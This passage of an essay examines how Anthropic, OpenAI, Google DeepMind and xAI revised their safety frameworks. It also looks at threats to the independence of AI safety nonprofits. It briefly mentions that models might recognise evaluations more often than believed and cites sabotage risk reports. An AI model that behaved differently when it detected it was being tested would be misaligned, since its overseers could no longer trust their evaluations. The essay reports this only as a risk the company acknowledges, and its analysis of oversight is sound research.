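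The additions are substantial too. Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals for its safety work, and grade its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report that covers its released models and the riskier internal ones, and explains why it decided to go ahead with them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways in which the company's assessment could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do this. It kept its existing protections against weapons misuse.

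### Edits made just before a rule would apply

Smaller edits reflect less well on Anthropic, mainly because of their timing. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to rush and made the tests worse.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, which no longer required protecting them from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger.

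The February 2026 rewrite removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The rewrite two weeks later left only one threshold for AI research, the much higher one of doubling the pace of progress.

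People worried about catastrophe should look for this pattern, but it has an innocent explanation. A company discovers what is wrong with a rule when it first tries to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster around that moment. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its admission, so outsiders still got much of the information even though they lost a guarantee.

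Some edits are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under the February text, a model had to give significant help towards a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model has to replace one of the world's few leading specialists. The new threshold requires less damage but more help, so one model might cross only the old threshold and another only the new one.

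### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post published with version 3.0 of its policy. The policy had worked in some ways, it said, pushing the company to build better filters for questions about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and this mostly did not happen. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trials finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned against regulation.

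A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later levels. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the highest standard of protection against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

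Anthropic's main argument in the policy is about competition. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its influence over the others and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

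This argument depends on how much a careful company reduces the risk from its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals' models add 10, for a total of 12. If the company pauses, its 2 points disappear, but its rivals become more dangerous without its research and example. The pause makes the world safer if the rivals' share rises to 11, but less safe if it rises to 15. The company should keep going only if it reduces its rivals' risk by more than the risk it adds, and at present the company makes both estimates itself.

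*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers some evidence of that influence. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. The frameworks that followed Anthropic's own are better evidence, because anyone can read them. Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence but speeds up the whole field. In the example, that speedup would add to the rivals' 10 points and make a pause look better.

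### What GovAI and the critics made of the rewrite

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought the competition problem was real and saw three options for Anthropic. It could have paused when the time came and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought the best option was to drop the promise and explain why.

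The old version also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have been very expensive. Similarly, in Lyon and Maxwell's model, a heavier penalty for hiding failures can lead a company with a good reputation to stay silent.

Williams and Freund still had serious worries about the rewrite. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger real, and might have spurred governments to act. Releasing a model while reporting that its risk is unacceptable won't have the same effect. Other companies might cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any new reporting. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level. If collective action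 is the problem, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had.

The competitive danger of pausing unilaterally also can't by itself explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise, because the exception in version 2 already allowed it to keep going if a rival was being careless. The rewrite spared Anthropic from having to invoke that exception in public while failing to meet a named standard. The new Risk Reports should reveal some of the same gaps, because Anthropic has to discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, but it doesn't have to pause if it falls short.

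Other critics were harsher. In November 2026 a broad group including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is partly fair. Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation and a log of changes. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied commitments to pause its biggest change, and the explanation never uses the word "pause".

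### What happened when Anthropic met its own threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's rewritten policy includes a threshold for AI research. One way to meet it is if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold in one year.

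While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic used a document for investors to announce that it had met the threshold for significant acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. METR, an outside evaluator, had already called it plausible that models crossed the threshold by July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

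Anthropic did not announce a pause, and its policy did not require one. At this threshold, the company plans ambitious security research, complete records of its internal AI development that AI will search for problems, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and internal testing that is better at defeating its safeguards than outside bug-bounty participants are. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had reached a version of the last goal for its biological-weapons filters in October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also planned to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development. In the investor document, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

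The announcement may not have triggered the outside review. Anthropic must commission one when it heavily redacts a report on a model that has crossed the threshold. The day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. The threshold now also covers the company's expected pace, but the review requirement still depends on a particular model having crossed it.

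The promise to delay if Anthropic is in the lead is closer to applying, because it covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop". But the promise also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which Anthropic would struggle to get in a close race.

Under version 2.2, the same finding would have required Anthropic to adopt a higher level of safeguards, and to pause if it could not put them in place, unless it used the exception for careless rivals. This requirement is the clearest example of what the rewrite removed. Yet the announcement also supports Williams and Freund's point about incentives. Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that it had met a threshold, before evidence from its current models had settled the question. It might well have waited for firmer evidence if the declaration could have shut down its main business.

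Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and push for laws that make its competitors stop too. In his essay the same month, Amodei proposed laws with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Both want binding rules for everyone, but they disagree about what Anthropic should do until those rules exist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the first version of the investor document that the company would not slow down alone and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research.

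### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In the second, it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability but continued to track abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It kept the main obligation, which is not to release a model with "High" ability in one of these areas until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the worse "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. Its leaders make these decisions with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. However, OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it promised that qualified outsiders would audit its test results, but in 2025 it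 promised outside testing only if testers were available and it thought the release warranted testing.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The announcement is the most useful condition, because it would tell outsiders that OpenAI had used the clause. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival is worth much less if the rival has almost no safeguards.

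Much like the exception in Anthropic's version 2, this clause starts from strong safeguards but allows them to be weakened. On paper, OpenAI's 2025 text therefore contains a firmer duty to halt than Anthropic's version 3.4, although OpenAI has done far less to present itself as the safe choice.

Google DeepMind moved towards conditional promises a year before Anthropic did. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said it would pause further development or release, or take additional precautions, if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said only that its response might involve a pause. Google also described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them. It strengthened parts of the framework in the third version, from September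 2025, adding the risk of AI manipulating people's beliefs on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, started later and promised less. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. It missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months and published one in August 2025. This version contained unusually precise numbers, which the organic cases suggest should make a standard easier to enforce. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, the honesty test that puts models under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. Anyone can check a number like that, but it obliges the company to do very little.

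### How far companies keep and specify their promises

Two studies have scored companies on their promises. In August 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked at whether companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. These included testing models before release, guarding model weights (the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy) and helping people recognise AI-generated content. The researchers scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed guide based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for guarding model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

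Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its model weights well but told nobody how could still get a zero. A company that described its measures and then neglected them would get credit for them. The results are therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises than that companies break them, so the researchers recommended that companies prove how they are keeping a commitment when they make it.

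In a December 2025 paper that they later revised, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Nearly every company failed to put a number on how much risk it would accept, or to name the AI capabilities that would make it pause development.

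The criteria come from older industries that know much more about how their products fail, so a low score may partly reflect how young the science is. But the paper first appeared two months before Anthropic's rewrite, when the company's commitment to pause was still in force. If frameworks were already this vague about when to stop, the rewrites removed less than the critics' language suggests.

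### Whether the changes reflect learning, branding or competition

If a company changes a safety rule because it has learned something, it should be able to point to evidence it lacked when it wrote the rule. Anthropic does this in its account of its biology tests. Its explanation for dropping the threshold for entry-level research work is weaker, because difficulty in ruling out a danger is normally a reason for more caution. Learning should also lead to stricter rules about as often as looser ones, unless the original rules were far too strict, which Stelling and colleagues' scores make hard to believe. Anthropic has made both kinds of change, but most of the stricter ones concern reporting and review, while most of the looser ones concern what the company must do before it can train or release a model.

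The Roadmap could provide better evidence. Anthropic has said it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it missed it, and it keeps an archive of old goals with their target dates. If it misses a difficult goal but leaves it unchanged, the policy is probably still affecting its behaviour. Dilution becomes the more likely explanation if Anthropic changes its hardest goals shortly before they are due, as it did with some earlier rules.

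Concern for its brand does not explain very well why Anthropic removed the pause commitment. The promise required almost nothing of Anthropic until a model reached a threshold the company could not handle, and meanwhile it made the company look principled. A firm that cared only about its image would have kept the promise and relied on the exception. Dropping it brought bad publicity, and Anthropic lost the trust of some of the people most committed to AI safety.

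Competition explains more of the change than safety branding does. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advertise safety to very different degrees, yet all three tied their safeguards more closely to their rivals' conduct between February 2025 and February 2026. They may have copied one another, but that would also be a form of competition, and it is the race to the bottom that Anthropic's policy was meant to prevent. The new laws on frameworks also give companies a reason to promise less, because courts can hold them to what they write. But Anthropic responds to those laws in a separate compliance document, so they put less pressure on the wording of its main policy.

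The brand probably had more effect on the presentation. Roadmaps and Risk Reports give a company something new to publish several times a year, and a post about greater transparency reads better than one about a withdrawn promise. The reports still have some value, because without the August one, METR would have had no public claim about the speed of Anthropic's research to dispute.

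## How outside groups lose or keep their independence

METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its own research speed because it is a separate organisation and was willing to contradict the company in public. AI companies can't rewrite an outside group's rules the way they rewrite their own safety frameworks, but they can give the group something to lose by speaking up if they fund it, hire its staff or show it things that other outsiders don't see.

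A group that depends on a funder can start avoiding some subjects without being bribed or asked to keep quiet, while still saying only what it believes. This is hard to detect because an observer has to notice criticism that never appeared. The best evidence usually comes from comparing what the group said before and after it received the money, what its funded and unfunded branches say, or how it treats its funder and the funder's competitors.

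### The Sierra Club and natural gas

The Sierra Club, one of the largest American environmental groups, took more than $25 million from the natural gas industry between 2007 and 2010. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, who ran the drilling company Chesapeake Energy. The money supported Beyond Coal, a campaign to block new coal-fired power stations and close old ones, and allowed the Club to hire more lawyers and organisers. Chesapeake stood to sell more gas if utilities burned less coal.

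The arrangement risked biasing what the Club said about gas, though it did not require the Club to say anything false about coal. Its executive director, Carl Pope, appeared in public with McClendon and promoted gas as a cleaner bridge to renewable energy. As drillers expanded hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, across Pennsylvania, local members who wanted to fight it complained that the national organisation was not much help. They could not ask whether the donations played a part, because the Club had kept them secret.

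Michael Brune replaced Carl Pope as head of the Sierra Club in 2010, learned that the Club was taking money from the gas industry, and got the board to stop. The Club says it gave up another $30 million in promised donations. *Time* magazine made the story public in February 2012, and that year the Club launched its Beyond Natural Gas campaign. Its Beyond Coal campaign survived because Michael Bloomberg's foundation pledged it $50 million in July 2011, about a year after the Club turned down the gas money.

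The money may have bought the Club's silence on fracking, but the timing also fits another explanation. Burning gas releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal, and many environmentalists who took no gas money thought it a reasonable stopgap in 2008. By 2012 they knew more about methane leaks and had seen what drilling did to rural Pennsylvania. Pope may well have believed everything he said. But nobody outside a small circle could judge whether the money had influenced him, and members learned of it too late to act on it.

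*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, studied public comments on proposed American regulations. It found that after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company, and its comments became more similar to the company's. This may be partly because companies chose nonprofits that were about to agree with them anyway. Even so, a regulator reading both comments would have thought two independent organisations had reached the same view.

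### Charity money tied to AI shares

AI safety nonprofits rely on a small number of donors, some of whom got rich, or are getting rich, from AI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the field, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of its philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures on its grants. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that the couple had moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), but the nonprofit would still have more to spend if Anthropic's shares went up.

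Much more money may follow. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion from a separate private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price. Coefficient Giving, by comparison, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares, and many of its early staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and ranks AI among the gravest risks. A good deal of this money will probably go to global health and animal welfare, and some will go to AI safety.

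The value of the founders' pledge also moves with the share price. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's value had slipped towards $1 trillion by 28 November. At exactly $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion, leaving some $37 billion less for future charity than nine days earlier.

A nonprofit that hopes for donations from Anthropic employees has much more to fear from annoying those donors than from lowering the company's share price. A critical report from a group with twenty staff is unlikely to move the price, and the group would bear only a tiny part of any loss. But suppose the group hopes to get $3 million a year from Anthropic employees, and the donors behind half of that would stop giving if it called for the company to stop training new models. Making that call would cost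 the group $1.5 million a year, whatever happened to the share price. The pressure may also be strongest before the money arrives. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so for now dozens of groups are hoping for donations that no one has promised them.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that donations would favour groups that test models, do technical research or design practical rules, and that little would probably go to groups such as PauseAI, which wants development halted. Donors might prefer the first kind of work on its merits, but funding it could still change the field a great deal without any group changing its mind, because groups that agree with Anthropic's approach would grow and the others would not. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing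 to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder could also reject PauseAI because it thinks protests don't work, and a rejected applicant can't easily tell which reason applied.

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies too large a share of the field's money and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. New donors from Anthropic would dilute Coefficient's influence if they decided for themselves where to give, but would increase it if they gave Coefficient their money to distribute.

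Outside groups can protect their independence by refusing some donations, but they differ widely in which ones they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it deals with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has usually been stricter. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees when Transformer asked in March 2026. The heads of the Center for AI Safety and MIRI are nonetheless two of Anthropic's loudest critics, so the lack of a published policy is a poor guide to how a group behaves, though having one would tell outsiders which donations the group accepts.

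Anthropic's safety policy says that outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's staff are socially close to the safety community and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares can therefore still hope for donations from employees with large shareholdings.

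Transformer has the same problem as the groups it covered, because Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The article discloses this and two further ties to people and organisations it mentions, and it still criticises Coefficient's influence. Readers who know about the funding can at least look for signs of favouritism, which the Sierra Club's members could not do.

### Jobs

People also move between safety groups and the companies. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote an influential report on power-seeking AI, and then went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. Transformer counted fewer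 than half as many from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

Nonprofits benefit when people move between them and AI companies. Someone who has worked at an AI company knows which safeguards are practical and which official explanations are nonsense, and a training programme looks successful when its graduates get good jobs. But these ties may make a nonprofit's staff hesitate to say that a particular colleague made a reckless decision, or that good people should refuse to work at the company. If this were happening, one would expect their published criticism to address "the industry" or "race dynamics" and name few names, and their private opinions to be much franker.

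Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, told readers that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. He was honest to mention this, and quite possibly nobody asked for a change. But readers can't compare the drafts, or know what, if anything, he left out of the first one because he expected his new employer to read it.

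Research on government officials suggests that the prospect of a private-sector job can make them either more lenient or tougher. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, and found that those who left for private practice had generally enforced the law more aggressively while in office, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. They found signs of leniency only in a small group of Washington lawyers who joined firms that defended clients against the regulator. An AI company might reward toughness in the same way if it wants a sharp critic to find its faults, but not if it wants a friendly name on its staff page.

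Some employees of AI companies criticize them publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two employees still at Anthropic publicly supported some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. It is unusual for a senior employee to say this publicly, and it is evidence against the idea that paid employees always stay silent. But Anthropic's leaders also warn about catastrophe, so Hubinger was giving a stronger version of a warning the company already permits. A harder test of independence would be a current employee publicly saying that a particular model should not have been released.

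Some companies have used contracts to discourage such criticism. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the clauses and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its own severance agreements had barred criticism, and released the people who had signed them. Owning shares can also discourage employees from criticizing a company, even without such a clause. NPR put Anthropic employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, and those who aren't founders could sell only a tenth of theirs on the first day of trading.

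### Privileged access

Outsiders can't study an unreleased model or read a company's internal records without the company's permission. A group that gets permission learns things its competitors can't, and journalists and officials start consulting it. The company can end that access and attention by not inviting the group back, so the group has reason to soften an embarrassing result, delay it until the company is ready, or accept conditions on what it may publish.

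OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set to check the results. It admitted that it should have pressed for the right to tell people earlier.

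Epoch AI gave up the freedom to tell readers something they would obviously want to know. People learned of the omission from an acknowledgement that Epoch AI added to its paper. This doesn't show that o3's score was wrong, and later models have done far better on the same test.

METR is the best counterexample to the concern that access softens a group's judgments. It has seen confidential Anthropic data and still published reviews that must have been unwelcome to the company. It may help that METR refuses the company's money, so access is all it has to lose. Some companies are now considering letting evaluators work inside their offices, which would let the evaluators see more but also give them more to lose. Readers can get some idea of whether access is softening a group's judgments by comparing its verdicts on companies that gave it access with its verdicts on companies that didn't,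 and by checking how often it publishes bad news about the companies that did.

### The case for staying close

Despite the risk to their independence, safety groups would be wrong to keep well away from AI companies if working closely with them prevents more harm than staying outside. A campaigner who has never seen how a company trains models may demand something impossible or miss the most important fault. Companies also make the decisions that most worry people who fear a catastrophe, such as whether to release a model, in a few meetings that outsiders don't attend.

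Karnofsky argues that companies should do more and more to reduce risk without slowing down. Critics see this as motivated reasoning because it is what an AI company would like to hear, but a convenient argument can still be correct. For example, if a filter blocks most requests for help with biological weapons and costs the company almost nothing, a friendly adviser will probably get it installed sooner than a hostile one.

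*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed, but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices. Some of that influence comes from money. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs congressional candidates who want AI safety rules. A rival organisation that wants lighter regulation planned to spend $125 million, so safety campaigners who turned down company money would have been outspent even more heavily. Those who took it now have to consider what happens if they and Anthropic want different laws.

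Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority shows that outsiders can also influence the institution. The farm colleges got what they wanted because the Authority needed them. A safety group that a company could quickly replace with a friendlier one is in a much weaker position, so before it agrees to work closely with the company, it ought to know what the company would lose if the group left.

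Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, expects Anthropic's employees to keep most of their pledges and thinks their money could do real good. He would be enthusiastic if they spent it on improving their own industry, which they understand better than malaria. But he warns that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable.

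### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a number of outsiders publicly broke with the company. The Center for AI Safety organised a three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories complain about Anthropic's safety branding and weakened pledges. They also charge that the company warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

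The signatories include the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, the Fields medallists Peter Scholze and James Maynard, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and the leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for everyone.

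That breadth attracted attention but limited what the signatories could ask for. Elmore and Verdon can agree that Anthropic's safety reputation is undeserved, but they could never agree on what it should do instead. The text contains no demand that Anthropic could meet, such as a date, a test or a law it should support. Several signatories also run AI businesses, and Hendrycks has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor. The charges could still be true, but readers who are skeptical of praise from people with Anthropic shares have reason to be somewhat skeptical here too.

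The charge about pledges refers mainly to the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, and it is largely right on the facts. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the organisers' complaint that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic has never hidden that it does both. The dispute is over whether it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one.

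The lobbying charge is harder to assess because "self-serving" is a claim about motive, and a single federal rule would suit Anthropic whether or not it also thought the rule was good policy. The charge partly reflects anger over a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic shared with a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing company proposals into legal language at lawmakers' request and left out some of what Anthropic eventually wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that when a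 company circulates a bill, people take it to be asking for what the bill contains.

The most careful argument from a signatory came from Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice, and that Anthropic has not done this. One can roughly check whether Anthropic meets this demand by asking how much of its money and political influence goes into changing the AI race.

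Defending the company in general terms, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that it had set out to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and so to make safety something companies compete on. Amodei had promised at the stock market launch to take as long as necessary over each system. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said. Mowshowitz, who is neither a defender nor a signatory, thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation needs.

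Nolan also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies. Adler said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the launch, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. At least part of the safety movement remained independent of the company.

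Hendrycks has also claimed that some groups supported the statement in private but were afraid to sign. He named none of them, so nobody can check. If he is right, their silence is what we would expect from groups that fear losing money, jobs or access. But groups might also have stayed away because they thought the wording unfair, objected to appearing beside accelerationists, or decided that an organisation that evaluates companies should not sign petitions about them. The names published on 18 November fit both explanations, since they include many professors and campaigners but nobody who gave METR, Epoch AI or FAR AI as an affiliation. Hendrycks could strengthen his claim without identifying anyone by saying how many groups told him this and what they feared losing.

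### Egg pledges with dates

Animal welfare groups kept their leverage over food companies by securing promises that were easy to check and damaging to break. From about 2015 they pressed supermarkets, restaurant chains and hotels to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They usually approached a company in private and started a public campaign if it refused. When it gave in, they asked for a published pledge with a deadline. McDonald's promised in September 2015 that its American restaurants would use only cage-free eggs within ten years, and finished early, around the start of 2024.

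The campaigners kept working after the announcement. The Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition led by the charity The Humane League, keeps a public list of pledges and asks companies for evidence as each deadline passes. Compassion in World Farming runs a tracker that shows what share of each company's eggs is cage-free. A company that misses its date or stops reporting can expect protesters again. The threat is believable because the campaigners have already beaten hundreds of companies this way.

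In its recent annual reports, the Open Wing Alliance says that companies have fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges that have come due. That is a very good record for voluntary promises, but the figure comes from the campaigners, who rely heavily on what companies tell them. It also gives every pledge equal weight, however many eggs the company buys. If nine small chains that each buy 1 million eggs a year switch to cage-free eggs as pledged, and one supermarket that buys 100 million does not, the fulfilment rate is 90%, but only about 8% of the eggs are cage-free.

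The US Department of Agriculture's hen counts are a useful check because they don't depend on either side. The cage-free share of the American laying flock rose from a little over a tenth in 2016 to about 40% in early 2024, but the industry estimated that it would need about two-thirds to satisfy every pledge. Most of the biggest American supermarket pledges were due at the end of 2025, and some retailers gave up on them well before then. Kroger lowered its target from 100% by 2025 to about 70% by 2030. Several states also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the campaigns don't account for the whole increase.

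Open Philanthropy helped pay for these campaigns. Carlsmith, who studied the results of its grants early in his work there, recalls being astonished by the numbers. The main funder of AI safety therefore has experience with a method that AI safety groups have barely used. They would find it harder to use, because checking whether a model is safe is more difficult than checking a barn for cages. But many AI promises are about actions rather than outcomes, such as publishing a report by a certain date or giving testers a month with a model before release. An outside group could track those as easily as cage-free pledges. It would also need some way to hurt a company that missed a deadline, and the brief surge of ChatGPT uninstalls in February 2026 suggests that customers could help.

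### Leon Sullivan takes back his name

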